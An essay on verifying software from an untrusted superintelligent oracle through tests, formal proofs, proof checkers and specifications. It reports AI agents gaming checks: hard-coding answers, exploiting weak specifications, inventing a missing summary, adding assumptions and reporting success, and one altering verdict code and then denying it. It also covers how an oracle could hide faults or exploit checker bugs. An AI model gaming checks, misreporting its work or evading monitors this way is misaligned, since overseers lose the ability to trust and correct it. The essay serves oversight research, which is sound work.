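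Adding more visible tests did not reliably narrow the gap. When the researchers added tests that combined features, the gap fell from 35 points to 9 on one database task, rose by 25 points on the C compiler, and hardly changed on several other tasks.

People can also overlook whole kinds of test case. Zhao and colleagues also examined a 186,000-line C compiler that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had written under human supervision. It passed a respected collection of more than 900 test programs and 97.8 per cent of SpecBench's visible tests, but only 83.3 per cent of the held-out ones. It handled valid programs well, but its main fault was accepting invalid ones, such as a program that calls a function with three numbers when the function takes two. The large collection contained only valid programs, so nobody had tested whether the compiler would reject invalid ones. Held-out tests also cover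 only the kinds of case that their writers thought to include.

Even secret tests can be too weak. *SWE-Proof* (2026) examined AI-written repairs to real software that had passed every hidden test in a widely used benchmark. An AI auditor wrote new tests to expose differences between each repair and a known correct one, and overturned 26.8 per cent of the repairs. In *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors* (2026), one agent searched 20,375 programs that had passed official tests and found 589 with bugs. Five agents together, including that one, found at least 906.

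Someone who looks for a program's weak points can evidently find faults that a fixed set of tests misses. But both kinds of auditor had a correct solution to compare with, and overseers often won't have one when they ask a superintelligence for something that people have never managed to write.

### Training incentives and deliberate deception

Most of these results are about what training rewards. Developers now train many models by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. A program scores the model's answers, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. If the scoring program accepts a shortcut, training can teach the model to use that shortcut.

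Helff and colleagues tested this by training two copies of the same model on the train puzzles. One copy earned its reward from the weaker checker, which accepted lists, and the other from a checker that also renamed the trains. For about 250 training steps, the first copy's scores from the two checkers rose together. Then its score from the weaker checker kept climbing while its other score levelled off, and by step 500 they were about 3.5 points apart on a ten-point scale. The second copy never developed a gap. Since the two runs differed only in which checker gave the reward, training with the weaker checker almost certainly caused the shortcuts.

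The comparison between commercial models is less conclusive. None of the models without this kind of training gave any shortcuts, but three of the eight model settings with it gave none either. Helff and colleagues also had to assume how OpenAI trained its models.

In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) compared four models before and after reinforcement learning, in eight situations where a model could score well by doing something its users did not want. All four did so more often after the training, by 32 to 170 per cent. Part of the increase may reflect greater ability, because some of the models had struggled before the training to get far enough in the harder tasks to cheat.

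A simple search can find wrong answers that a weak checker accepts. In *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, Ray (2026) built a deliberately faulty checker for arithmetic and searched a prepared pool of answers for wrong ones it would accept. In 94 of 100 trials, the search found one within two attempts. In a small study of code, a checker that ran visible tests and relied on printed output accepted all 16 wrong programs, while a stricter one with hidden tests rejected them all. Ray warns that the perfect result applies only to the cases in the study.

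The evidence of deliberate deception is much weaker. The stored table in SpecBench could serve only to pass tests, so it is reasonable to call it deliberate cheating, but the agent was pursuing a high score rather than some hidden aim. The disguised lists of train cars look like concealment, but Helff and colleagues say their method can't show whether a model explicitly planned its shortcut. In the clearest case, reported by Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 3.7 had to summarise several articles, one of which was missing. It read the scoring program, saw that it checked little more than the format, and invented a summary of the missing article.

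These experiments apply most directly to an oracle that wants a high score. Such an oracle has reason to take shortcuts, and held-out tests are a good defence because shortcuts tend to fail on new cases. An oracle with other aims would know that its program also had to pass the held-out tests, so it would try to write one that scored equally well on the visible and held-out tests, and put any fault where tests were unlikely to reach. Held-out tests can therefore reveal cheating, but a clean result doesn't distinguish an honest oracle from one that has hidden a fault.

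### Average errors and worst cases

Random held-out tests can show that a program is rarely wrong on the kind of input the overseers sampled, which is enough for many purposes. If a chess engine errs on one position in a thousand and each error loses at most one game, the overseers can estimate the total loss and decide whether to accept it without a theory of the oracle's motives.

Overseers can't estimate a program's worst-case behavior from random tests. Suppose a program has passed three billion random tests, so its error rate is very probably below one in a billion. If the overseers use it 10,000 times on inputs of the same kind, the chance of meeting an error is at most about one in 100,000. But that figure assumes that the important inputs arrive at random. If the program fails only in the circumstances that would matter most to the oracle, it will fail when they occur, however low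 its average error rate was before then.

Testing can settle how a program behaves in the worst case only if the overseers can try every input. A function that takes a single 32-bit number has about 4.3 billion possible inputs, and an ordinary computer can test them all if the function is fast. A function of two such numbers has about 18 quintillion, which would take almost 600 years at a billion tests a second. The overseers would also need a trustworthy way to find every correct answer, and the function's output would have to depend only on its input. They might therefore ask the oracle to build a program partly from very small pieces that they can test completely. They would still have to show that the pieces work together correctly, which requires reasoning about the code itself if the whole program has too many inputs to try.

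## Checking a proof that the program meets its specification

A formal proof can cover all of a program's inputs, including those that nobody has time to test. Overseers probably couldn't write such a proof about a superintelligence's code, but they can ask the oracle for one. People first write a specification, a precise statement of what the program must do, in a language that computers can process. The oracle returns a program and a formal proof that it meets the specification. A small program called a proof checker then accepts the proof only if every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. If any step fails, the overseers don't run the oracle's program.

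Suppose the program adds up the whole numbers from 1 to *n*, and the specification requires the result to be *n*(*n* + 1)/2. The proof can first show that the total is 0 when *n* is 0, as required. It can then show that if the total is right for some *n*, adding *n* + 1 gives (*n* + 1)(*n* + 2)/2, which is the right total for the next number. Together, these two steps cover every *n*. But if the program stores numbers as signed 32-bit integers, the second step fails when *n* reaches 65,536, because the total is too large to store. The checker would reject the proof until someone changed the program or limited the specification to smaller numbers.

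Leonardo de Moura is the chief architect of Lean, a programming language in which people can also write formal proofs. In *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?*, de Moura (2026) points out that tests don't catch a wrong assumption that they share with the code, whereas a proof forces people to state the assumption. A specification can also be a slow program simple enough for people to see that it is right. In the slides *Lean*, de Moura (2026) describes writing a three-line function that applies an operation to every item in a tree of data. An AI returned 70 lines containing a more efficient version and a proof that the two always give the same result.

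### What people have to understand

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) argue in *Provably Safe Systems* that people would need to understand only the specification and the proof checker. They would not have to follow the proof, and the program could be too complicated for anyone to analyse. In this scheme, the AI may write the program and the proof, but it must not write the checker.

The argument relies on proofs being much easier to check than to find. The number of possible proofs grows exponentially with their length, so finding the right one may take a superintelligence, but checking it takes a single pass. Tegmark and Omohundro give the example of Metamath, which has a checker of only 300 lines that a programmer could study in a day. If the rules are sound and the checker applies them correctly, even a superintelligence can't get a false conclusion accepted, because no sequence of permitted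 steps leads to one.

Checking a proof suits overseers who fear manipulation. ImperialViolet's blog post *We have proof automation now* (2026) points out that once the statement is correct, in theory only the existence of its proof matters, not the contents. The overseers can therefore leave the proof unread, which prevents the oracle from using it to persuade them. The proof works like a certificate for a single answer, except that it covers everything the program will ever output. But the checker still has to read the proof, so the oracle might try to fool the checker instead.

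### A contradiction in two steps

Many verification tools write a long formula that can be true only if some input makes the program break its specification, then pass it to a program called a solver. If the solver finds values that make the formula true, anyone can substitute them and confirm that the program has a fault. The overseers hope the solver will instead return "unsatisfiable", meaning that no such values exist, but that result gives them no values to check, so they need other evidence that it is right.

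Philipp (2026), in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, gives a small example of such evidence. Each of *x* and *y* is either true or false, and all four of these clauses must hold:

1. *x* or *y*
2. *x* or not *y*
3. not *x* or *y*
4. not *x* or not *y*

The solver's certificate has two steps, numbered 5 and 6. Step 5 is the claim that *x* must be true, based on clauses 1 and 2. The checker tests this by setting *x* to false. Clause 1 then requires *y* to be true, which makes clause 2 false, so *x* must be true. Step 6 is the claim that no values of *x* and *y* work, based on step 5 and clauses 3 and 4. Since *x* is true, clause 3 requires *y* to be true, which makes clause 4 false, so the four clauses contradict each other.

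The checker never had to search, because each step listed the clauses to use, in order. With only two variables, it could instead have tried all four combinations of true and false. With 300 variables there are about 10<sup>90</sup> combinations, too many to try, but the checker can still follow a certificate in the same way. Philipp's checkers accepted certificates of up to 4.6 gigabytes.

A false certificate should fail at a specific step. If someone deleted clause 4, setting both *x* and *y* to true would satisfy the other three clauses. Step 6 would then not produce a contradiction, and a correct checker would reject the certificate.

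### Undecidability

Computer scientists proved long ago that this kind of verification is impossible in general. No procedure can correctly decide for every program whether it will eventually stop, and the same is true of most other questions about what programs do. This would make the overseers' task impossible if they had to judge every program that someone might write.

The overseers don't have to work out whether every program meets its specification, because they can refuse any program that comes without a proof. Consider a program that takes a whole number, halves it if it is even, and otherwise triples it and adds one, repeating this until it reaches 1. Starting from 6, it goes through 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4 and 2 before it stops. The Collatz conjecture states that the program stops from every starting number, and mathematicians failed for decades to settle it. But an oracle that has to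 supply a program that provably stops can add a limit of a million steps, after which the program reports failure. The program is then slightly less capable, but proving that it stops is easy and doesn't require settling the conjecture.

Tegmark and Omohundro also recommend that people never run a system that doesn't provably obey their requirements. They add that if a safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate it, because even the largest computer has a finite number of states. This is right in principle, since a proof could go through every state in turn, but that proof might be too long for any computer to store. A safe program may therefore have no proof that anyone could write down, so the overseers' rule will exclude some good programs. An oracle could also pretend that it had failed to find a proof, which would deprive the overseers of a useful program but would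 not get an unsafe one accepted.

### What AI had proved by late 2026

Until recently, proofs took too much work for this procedure to be practical for most software. According to the blog ImperialViolet, the engineers who verified seL4, a small operating-system kernel, spent about ten times as long on proofs as on design and implementation, and wrote more than twenty lines of proof for every line of code. By July 2026, the blog reports, language models could prove detailed properties of part of a decompression program in about 20 minutes, using a fraction of a 20-dollar monthly subscription. The models had to rewrite some of the code to make the proofs easier, and the finished program ran ten times slower than the standard one.

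A larger case came in February 2026, when de Moura announced that Claude had converted zlib, a widely used compression library, into Lean with minimal human guidance. Claude wrote a readable version, checked that it passed the library's existing tests, and then proved theorems about it. The main theorem states that, at every compression level, compressing and then decompressing any data smaller than one gigabyte returns the original. It doesn't show that the data gets smaller, since two programs that left the data unchanged would also satisfy it. The size limit is another restriction that makes a proof easier, and de Moura expected that a human engineer would have removed it.

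The zlib library is easier to verify than a database because it has a clear published standard and works through its data in sequence. In the same essay, de Moura wrote that AI could not yet prove a 100,000-line compiler correct. More ambitious work has started since then. Lean FRO (2026), the non-profit that develops Lean, describes a joint project to verify the protocol behind the messaging service Signal and the code that implements it.

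*AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (Hickey, 2026) describes a project in which Hickey directed a small group of AI agents through ordinary consumer subscriptions. In five weeks, the agents produced a compiler for a simple language, a program that runs several tasks at once, and a processor design that Hickey submitted for manufacture. No person reviewed the proofs, because Hickey wanted to reserve human attention for the statements, the designs and the main decisions. Hickey was engaged for about 37 hours of one recorded 117-hour period.

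The links in this chain vary in strength, and Hickey reports how each was checked. Lean checked the step from the specification to some of the circuit descriptions, while solver-based tools checked that later forms of the design matched earlier ones. In the first version submitted, only 288 of the 902 one-bit storage circuits came from descriptions that Lean had checked. Agents had written the other 614 directly in a hardware language. The manufacturer does not expect to deliver the chip until May 2027, so nobody has tested a physical one. Hickey specializes in formal verification, so the project doesn't show that other people could do the same.

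Machine-checked proofs can be very long. Fermat's Last Theorem states that *a*<sup>*n*</sup> + *b*<sup>*n*</sup> = *c*<sup>*n*</sup> has no solution in positive whole numbers when *n* is greater than 2. Anthropic's proof of it, written in Lean, has 13 million lines, according to Trail of Bits' *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin*. Reading it at one line per second without stopping would take five months.

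These results make it much more plausible that a superintelligence could supply the proofs the overseers want. They also make the overseers more dependent on the checker, because proofs this long are impractical for people to check themselves.

### Bugs outside the proof

Tegmark and Omohundro's claim about what people need to understand leaves out several things that people have to trust. The trusted base is everything that must work correctly for a verification result to hold. For a program written in Lean, it includes the specification and the proof checker, but also the compiler, the runtime that manages the program's memory, and the computer itself.

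In April 2026, kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* described an attempt to break the verified version of zlib by fuzzing it, or running it on huge numbers of altered or random inputs to look for crashes. The blog's author removed the theorems and documentation, because the Claude agent doing the work might have given up early if it knew the code came with proofs. The agent ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours, executing the program more than 105 million times.

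The agent found two bugs, both outside the proved part. One was a memory error in Lean's runtime, which affected every version of Lean 4 up to that point. The other was in the part of the library that opens archive files. That code didn't check an archive's stated size, so a tiny file could make the program request far more memory than the computer had and crash.

The fuzzers found no memory errors in the library's own Lean code. This is only limited evidence that the proofs helped, because the fuzzers were mainly looking for memory errors, and Lean's design prevents most of those whether or not anyone has proved a theorem about the code. kirancodes.me also mentions earlier tests of CompCert, a verified C compiler, which are better evidence for the value of proof. Testers found no bugs in CompCert's verified optimisation stages but did find some in its unverified front end.

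If an oracle knew of a flaw in the runtime, it could write a program that met its specification according to the proof but triggered the flaw when run. The overseers can't rule out such an attack by checking the proof more carefully, but they can limit the damage by running the program on an isolated machine.

### False proofs that passed the checker

The checker can also be wrong. In Lean, a kernel of a few thousand lines decides whether to accept a proof. On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an apparent disproof of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance, and the kernel accepted it. According to de Moura's account, quoted in skybrian's *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, the kernel failed to check one part of certain complicated definitions, and the proof hid an invalid expression there. On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of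 a contradiction, and the Lean team had a fix ready an hour after the report.

A flaw like this is as serious as a checker's flaws can be, because anything follows from a contradiction in ordinary logic. Someone who knew about the bug could have "proved" any theorem, including that a dangerous program met its specification. The false disproof was discovered within three days, but mathematicians would obviously want to examine its conclusion. A false proof that a compression program works correctly would attract much less attention.

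The disproof also passed a second checker, nanoda, which Chris Bailey had written independently in another language. nanoda checked the part that Lean's kernel missed, but the version in use was a week old and had an unrelated bug. The disproof exploited both bugs. It contained an invalid expression that Lean's kernel did not check and that the old nanoda checked but accepted. nanoda's bug was fixed only a week before Lean's was reported. Kumar believed this timing was a coincidence but could not rule out that the AI model had seen a report of the nanoda bug.

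De Moura concluded that independent checking still works, because a false proof had to exploit two different bugs, but that people who rely on it need current versions of both checkers. This is reasonable when the errors are accidental. If each checker had a one-in-a-thousand chance of accepting a false proof, and their errors were unrelated, only one false proof in a million would pass both. But that calculation doesn't apply to an oracle that deliberately searches for a proof that both will accept. A second checker makes the search harder, but how much harder depends on the bugs that remain.

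The July bug was one of several. Six days before the fix, Lean FRO's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) had corrected another kernel flaw, which Patrick Hulin found with help from the AI model GPT-5.6 Sol. On 21 August, Lean FRO's *Lean 4.33.1* (2026) tightened the kernel's treatment of definitions again. Capable models make such flaws easier to find, which helps both people repairing the checker and anyone attacking it. A superintelligent oracle might find flaws that nobody else has found.

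Some of these flaws are dangerous only if people check proofs carelessly. A Lean file can contain small programs that run while Lean processes it, usually to help construct the proof, so anyone who opens an oracle's file in the ordinary way may be running the oracle's code alongside the kernel. Exploiting Hulin's bug required such a program, which could already have made Lean accept bad proofs by cruder methods. It is safer to export the finished proof as data and check it separately. Lean FRO recommends a tool called comparator for proofs that may be dishonest, and Hulin's bug did not affect it. But Lean FRO's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) warns that the bug behind the Collatz disproof could get past comparator. Lean FRO's *The Lean Language Reference* describes flaws that survive export and can mislead people who don't also use an outside checker such as nanoda.

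In September, the security firm Trail of Bits published a very short "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that Lean appeared to accept. For one text-handling function, the definition Lean used in proofs disagreed with the compiled code, which was enough to produce a contradiction. The kernel was not at fault this time. The false proof worked only because it used an optional shortcut in which Lean runs compiled code and assumes the result is right.

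Listing this proof's assumptions in Lean would have revealed the shortcut. Hickey's project avoided the problem by allowing only Lean's three standard assumptions and checking the list for every theorem. Work on verifying Microsoft's cryptographic code is less strict and, Philipp notes, relies on Lean's compiler for some of its checking. Overseers could allow only the three standard assumptions, though some proofs would then take longer to check.

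### Trusting neither the agents nor the solvers

Tools that rely on solvers have a much larger trusted base than Lean's kernel. Verus, for example, verifies Rust programs by translating each program and its specification into queries for z3, a solver from Microsoft. It accepts the program if z3 returns "unsatisfiable" for every query. The result depends on both z3 and the translation being correct, and both are large and change often.

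AI agents have already found ways round proof-checking tools. Philipp cites an industrial report in which a coding agent couldn't complete some proofs, added an assumption that made the failures disappear, and reported success. In a separate research project, a model learned to do much the same.

Philipp's project tried to remove both the agents and the solvers from the trusted base. Philipp decided what to build and reviewed the specifications, while agents, mostly running Claude Opus 5.5, wrote all the code and proofs. A solver's answer counted only if it came with a certificate that a verified checker accepted.

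For most kinds of certificate, the agents built two checkers. They first wrote a specification in Isabelle, an older system for machine-checked proofs, and proved that any certificate the checker accepted would establish the solver's claim. Isabelle then generated a slow checker from this work. Other agents wrote a faster one in Rust and verified it with Verus. After review, the specifications were frozen, and software was meant to stop the agents from changing them.

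The faster checkers depended on z3 through Verus, so the project still required trust in z3, which it was meant to avoid. The agents therefore modified z3 to produce a certificate with each "unsatisfiable" result, and ran the certificates through the checkers. They did this for all 3,726 queries that Verus generated for 20 software packages, including the three fast checkers. Both checkers accepted 3,710 of the certificates. The other 16 queries involved fixed-length binary numbers and went to a separate system with only one checker. Another tool confirmed in each case that the final stage of Verus's translation was correct.

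Each certificate also had to pass a checker that came from Isabelle and did not need Verus, so certification did not rely only on a checker whose own verification depends on the answers it was helping to certify. The perfect score is less impressive than it sounds, because the other 17 packages were small examples that Philipp or the agents had written. Philipp acknowledges that the result doesn't show how the method would do on arbitrary Verus code. The extra checking took a manageable amount of time, about as long as Verus had taken to verify the packages.

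The project also showed that there was good reason to distrust the existing tools. It uncovered errors in five solvers, including z3, which in some cases returned "unsatisfiable" when a solution existed. Three proof checkers had errors too. One accepted a final step that led to no contradiction, like step 6 in the example once clause 4 is deleted. None of the solver errors affected the questions the project certified. Philipp reported most of the errors in November 2026, and the developers of z3 and another solver, clasp, responded with fixes within days.

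A new solver called Sundance ignored commands that withdrew earlier assumptions, so it produced a proof about a different problem from the one it had received. One of Philipp's own verified checkers accepted the proof because it was valid. A checker therefore also has to read the original problem and confirm that the proof addresses it. Otherwise, an oracle could satisfy the overseers by proving something true but irrelevant.

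### Planted defects

Philipp then tested the project's defences by planting known defects and counting how many got through. The first plan was to let AI agents invent their own attacks, but the models' safety training made them refuse or stop, so the main agent compiled a fixed list instead. These are the results before any repairs:

| Kind of defect | Planted | Accepted |
|---|---|---|
| False certificates | 5 | 0 |
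| Faults in translating questions for the solver | 39 | 0 |
| Changes to frozen specifications | 3 | 2 |
| Hidden ways to skip a proof | 4 | 2 |
| Tests that could never fail | 7 | 7 |
| Checkers altered to print the wrong verdict | 3 | 3 |

The verified checkers and the translation check stopped everything, and all 14 failures were in the ordinary software and procedures around them. For example, the protection on specifications blocked changes made through the agents' editing tools but not through typed commands. The most serious failure was in the few lines of code that print the verdict. Verus could prove that the checker reached the right decision, but a small change to those lines could make it print "verified" after rejecting a proof. One agent had made this change before the first plan was abandoned, and then reported that it had created nothing.

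After repairs, the defences stopped every defect on the list. This is only modest evidence of security, because Philipp's team of agents had used the same list to design the repairs. The agents also worked under the same user account as the software that policed them, so a determined agent might still have disabled it. For an untrusted oracle, the overseers would want to keep the specifications, the checkers and the code that prints verdicts on a machine that the oracle's programs can't alter.

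### Making the trusted base smaller and visible

Adding checkers helps only if they fail in different ways. Carneiro's *Lean4Lean* describes a checker for Lean written in Lean, with proofs that parts of it are correct. The work uncovered a flaw that the Lean developers then fixed. But the checker copied the official kernel's approach to certain definitions, so it also had the bug behind the Collatz disproof. In that case nanoda was more useful, even though its old version failed, because its author had handled the same definitions differently.

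Philipp's two checkers had separate code and used different proof tools, but models from a single family wrote both, and some agents read the work they were supposed to duplicate. Philipp says this makes shared mistakes more likely and suggests using a second family of models for one checker in each pair. Overseers could also have people write one of the checkers, since a checker can be short enough for that. They could keep every proof and recheck it whenever someone repairs a checker.

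People can list whatever they can't remove from the trusted base. Each result in Philipp's project comes with what the paper calls a trust manifest, a list of everything that someone must still take on trust. Software compares the list with the code and reports an error if an agent has added a shortcut that the list doesn't mention. The listed items include Isabelle's kernel, several compilers, the first stages of Verus's translation and the code that reads input files. Some of these have known faults. Philipp knew of three bugs in the project's version of Verus that could each make it accept a false claim, and he relied on the Isabelle checkers to make up for them.

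The list also includes the specifications. Philipp considers them the most important item, because software can stop an agent from changing a specification but can't check whether it matches what people wanted.

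## Getting the specification right

If a specification leaves out something people wanted, a program can leave it out too and still come with a valid proof.

### An empty list is in order

Amster, Baker and colleagues (2026) illustrate the problem in *claimcheck* with a request to sort a list. If the specification requires only that the output be in increasing order, a program that always returns an empty list meets it, because an empty list contains nothing out of order. Even a flawless proof checker would accept a proof that this program meets the specification.

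The obvious repair is to require that the output contain the same items as the input. This rules out the empty list, but if "the same items" means only that every item in each list appears somewhere in the other, a program could still turn 3, 1, 3 into 1, 3. The specification has to require that each item appear the same number of times in both lists. A list of numbers then has only one acceptable output. In a list of people sorted by age, two people aged 30 could still come out in either order, so the specification also has to cover ties if their order matters.

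An AI model has exploited almost exactly this gap. *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025) includes a task in which a program must sort a list and remove duplicates. Its specification requires a number to be in the output exactly when it is in the input and occurs once in the output. The model returned the empty list. If the input contains a 5, then 5 is not in the output and does not occur once there, so both halves of the condition are false. Because they agree, the condition holds. The specification should have required separately that the output contains every number in the input and that it contains none of them twice.

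### A model trained on weak specifications

Training can teach a model to exploit such gaps. In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, Tan (2026) trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, to write programs in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier that tries to prove that each program meets its specification. Each of the 618 training tasks contained a formal specification and a blank space for the program. The model earned 1 point if its program compiled and passed the verifier, 0.1 if it only compiled, and nothing otherwise. It also earned nothing if it changed the specification or switched off the verifier, so the scoring did not reward the crudest ways of cheating.

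On 265 tasks that Tan kept out of the training, the average reward rose from 0.022 to a peak of 0.581. Tan examined the model's answers to five of these tasks and found that many were very short. The specification for one task, Cowbell Packing, required only that the answer not be negative, and the model's entire program returned 0. Another task asked for the remaining area of a farm. Its specification contained a function that calculated *ab* − *a* − *b* + 1 and required the answer to equal the result, so the model called that function.

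Tan counts both answers as "specification hacking", but overseers should worry only about the cowbell program, which ignores its input. The farm program returns the right area as long as the formula is right, so it is a problem for someone teaching a model to program, but not for someone who just wants a working program.

Five tasks are too few to show how much of the improvement came from weak specifications. Tan then had another model, Claude Opus 4.5, rate 2,334 tasks. Tan kept the 1,149 that seemed reasonably faithful to their descriptions, did not give away too much of the solution and were not trivial, then trained the model again. The average reward on held-out tasks now peaked at 0.247 and fell to 0.097 by the end. This fits Tan's diagnosis but doesn't confirm it, because the new tasks also came from more sources and the filter had removed the easiest ones.

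Tan's small model found these gaps by trial and error. A superintelligent oracle could probably find subtler ones just by reading the specification. It could also choose, from the programs that satisfy the specification, one that serves its own aims.

### How often specifications are wrong

People sometimes call a program verified when it has hardly any specification. Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, reproduced an earlier system in which a model writes Dafny programs. On a popular set of simple coding tasks, the verifier accepted 99.1 per cent of the programs. But 94.7 per cent of the accepted programs contained no statement of what their result should be, so the verifier had established only basic properties of them, such as that they would eventually stop. Only 1.9 per cent referred to a separately defined specification. Vempaty and colleagues blame the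 practice of summarising the system's performance with a single verification rate, rather than the system itself, which had never asked for such statements.

In Vempaty and colleagues' own system, an AI agent wrote a separate specification that every program had to refer to. About 11 per cent of the verified programs in one set of tasks and 15 per cent in another still failed hidden tests. They caution that this doesn't prove the specifications were at fault in every case. But if the verifier and the tests were both correct, there are few other explanations.

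A specification can also be right for some cases and wrong for others. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) describes security software that AI agents wrote and proved correct, including an implementation of FrodoKEM, an encryption scheme. One routine always packed two bits into each number, which is correct only for the smallest version of the scheme. The proofs succeeded, and the smallest version passed its tests. Only tests with published answers for the larger versions exposed the mistake, so testing is still useful after a proof.

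Estimates of how well AI models write specifications vary widely. In *Certified Program Synthesis with a Multi-Modal Verifier* (2026), one system's specifications matched the intent of the problem in 97.4 per cent of cases. *Verus-SpecGym* (2026) reports less encouraging results. Some of the specifications that agents wrote accepted wrong outputs, others rejected right ones, and the agents did worse on harder problems. People also cannot always rely on the reference specifications they use to judge a model's work. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (2026) found errors in a benchmark's references as well as in the specifications that Claude wrote. Claude's errors were more often missing requirements than wrong ones, and a missing requirement is what made the empty list acceptable.

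### Ways to check a specification

The overseers can test a specification before they ask for a program. They take an input, such as the list 3, 1, 2, and see whether the specification accepts the right output and rejects several wrong ones. The incomplete sorting specification would accept an empty list as the output, which reveals the gap. The test finds a gap only if one of the wrong outputs they try exposes it.

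Barstad suggests using a narrow program to search for such gaps. It would look for two pieces of code that fit the same description but behave differently. If it found one that sorts a list and another that returns an empty list, the overseers would know what they had left out of the description. Some differences would be harmless, such as the order in which people of the same age are listed, so a person would still have to decide which ones matter.

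Another method is to translate the specification back into ordinary language. In Amster and colleagues' tool, one model describes the specification in English without seeing the original request, and a second model compares this description with the request. In one example, the request was for a program that removes the first item of a list, but the specification described removing the last. The first model described the output as everything except the last item, and the second detected the mismatch. If the first model had seen the request, it might have misread the specification as matching it.

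Amster and colleagues tested this on 182 Dafny examples that passed Dafny's verifier even though the specification did not match the request. The tool caught 94.5 per cent of the mismatches and accepted 91.7 per cent of the specifications that did match. The average of the two figures was 93.1 per cent, against 84.0 per cent for a single model that saw the request and the specification together. When the second model also saw the specification, the benefit almost disappeared with the strongest model. The mismatches came from deliberate edits to short textbook programs, so the results may not carry over to a mismatch that a superintelligence has chosen because reviewers would miss it.

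A specification that looks faithful can still guarantee nothing if its assumptions contradict each other. *Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) describes a formal statement about the zeros of a mathematical function that had passed a back-translation check. Reviewers later found that no set of numbers could satisfy all its assumptions, so the proof established nothing. The project now replaces each theorem's conclusion with a meaningless placeholder and reruns the proof. If the proof still works, it never depended on the conclusion, most likely because the assumptions are contradictory. The equivalent mistake for a program would be a guarantee that applies only to inputs that cannot exist.

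*SpecGuard* (Biyani and Dvijotham, 2026) looks for a different fault, a conflict between a task's description and its tests. In one case, a coding agent deleted a security defence that the description required it to keep, because a corrupted test required the deletion. The agent then reported that all tests had passed.

SpecGuard tries to prove that a task is broken before anyone gives it to an agent. One AI agent reads the description and the existing code, but not the tests, and writes a specification in Lean. A second agent translates the tests into Lean, and a third connects the two. If the specification requires the answer 4 for some input and a test requires 5, no program can satisfy both, and Lean can check a proof of this.

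Biyani and Dvijotham tried this on 349 software tasks with deliberately corrupted tests. The best model at detecting conflicts found 72.8 per cent of them, and the best at proving them proved 51.1 per cent. With SpecGuard, GPT-5.6 Sol wrongly cleared 8.1 per cent of the broken tasks, compared with 39.8 per cent when it judged them directly. But with SpecGuard it also gave no verdict in about a third of cases, and its false alarms on sound tasks rose from 2.3 to 6.0 per cent. Of 22 conflicts from real projects, it reported nine, wrongly cleared one and reached no conclusion on twelve.

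Even a proved conflict can concern the wrong specification. The researchers inspected 60 proved conflicts and judged that the formal versions were faithful in 52. They also traced 99 wrong verdicts to a cause. Most came from the step that connects the specification to the tests, and none came from Lean's proof checking. SpecGuard also doesn't address the weakness that Tan's model exploited. Requiring that the answer not be negative is compatible with every correct test of Cowbell Packing, so there is no conflict to prove.

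These checks would help overseers who write the specification themselves or have a weaker AI they trust draft it. Letting the oracle write it would be unwise, because the oracle could leave a gap on purpose and then supply a program that exploits the gap.

### Tasks that nobody can specify formally

For many tasks, nobody knows how to write a complete specification. People can't state in logic what makes an explanation clear, and nobody has a formula to predict whether a new material will crack after ten years. Barstad suggests two substitutes, both narrow programs that the oracle would write and the overseers would test.

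For a program that simulates physical systems, measurements take the place of a specification. The overseers compare the program's predictions with experiments whose results the oracle has not seen. Barstad prefers simulators that are as general as possible, because people can test the same code on many systems. It is harder to fit a false rule about brains into code that must also predict how a flower and a gut behave. Barstad also wants simulators that accept incomplete information. Given a range of possible starting conditions, such a program would return the range of possible outcomes.

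The other substitute is a program that predicts human judgements, such as whether a careful programmer would find a piece of code readable. The overseers would test it on people the oracle had no data about. Barstad advises collecting plenty of data on people's responses in advance, perhaps including eye movements and the time between keystrokes, because a program that has to match all of these is harder to fake. The program could also give no answer when its confidence is low.

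Barstad argues that a narrow program can predict people in some restricted situations, even though people are generally intelligent. For example, a calculator can predict a cooperative person's answers to simple multiplication questions. Barstad regards it as an open question whether checkable programs could predict human judgements in useful situations. Possible methods range from large collections of readable rules to emulations of whole brains. Barstad warns that an emulated brain might be conscious and suffer, so people should avoid running any emulation that could.

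People can check both kinds of program only within the test range. A predictor of human judgement has a further weakness when people use it to choose between options. Suppose it wrongly predicts approval for one bad argument in a thousand, and a search uses it to pick the most convincing of a million bad arguments. It will wrongly predict approval for about a thousand of them, and the search will choose one of these. Barstad thinks imperfect scores can still be useful. A rough measure of code readability would probably improve the code, and people could correct the measure when they saw obvious faults in the results. This is plausible for readability, where people can look at the result, but less so for arguments that are too dangerous to show anyone.

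Even a perfect predictor would only report what people would think. If careful people would approve a flawed design, the program would correctly predict their approval.

### Guarantees about the physical world

Some researchers hope to prove things about the physical world as well. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a framework with three parts. A world model describes how an AI's outputs would affect the world, a safety specification defines which outcomes are acceptable, and a verifier checks that, according to the model, the outputs meet the specification. Tegmark and Omohundro, whose own proof scheme has similar aims, are co-authors.

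Andrew Dickson replies in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that proofs apply to symbols and not to the world. His example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers had used a verification tool to show that its landing software would not fail because of its own bugs. They had not proved anything about the landing itself, or even that a faulty transistor would not stop the computer. About half of all missions to Mars have failed, and one analysis attributes only about a fifth of the risk to software.

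Biology is even harder. Dickson argues that predicting precisely how a new virus would affect someone requires simulating the virus and the person's whole body over years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one unusually simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. The simulation would also need to start from detailed measurements of the body, which nobody can yet collect.

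Nora Ammann, who also co-wrote the framework, replies in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that a model has to be sound but doesn't have to be precise. A model is sound if the real outcome always lies within the range it allows. Suppose a tank starts at between 18 and 22 degrees, and a heater warms it by between 1 and 3 degrees a minute. After five minutes, its temperature must be between 23 and 37 degrees. The model does not predict the exact temperature, but it is enough to prove that the tank stays below 40 degrees during that time.

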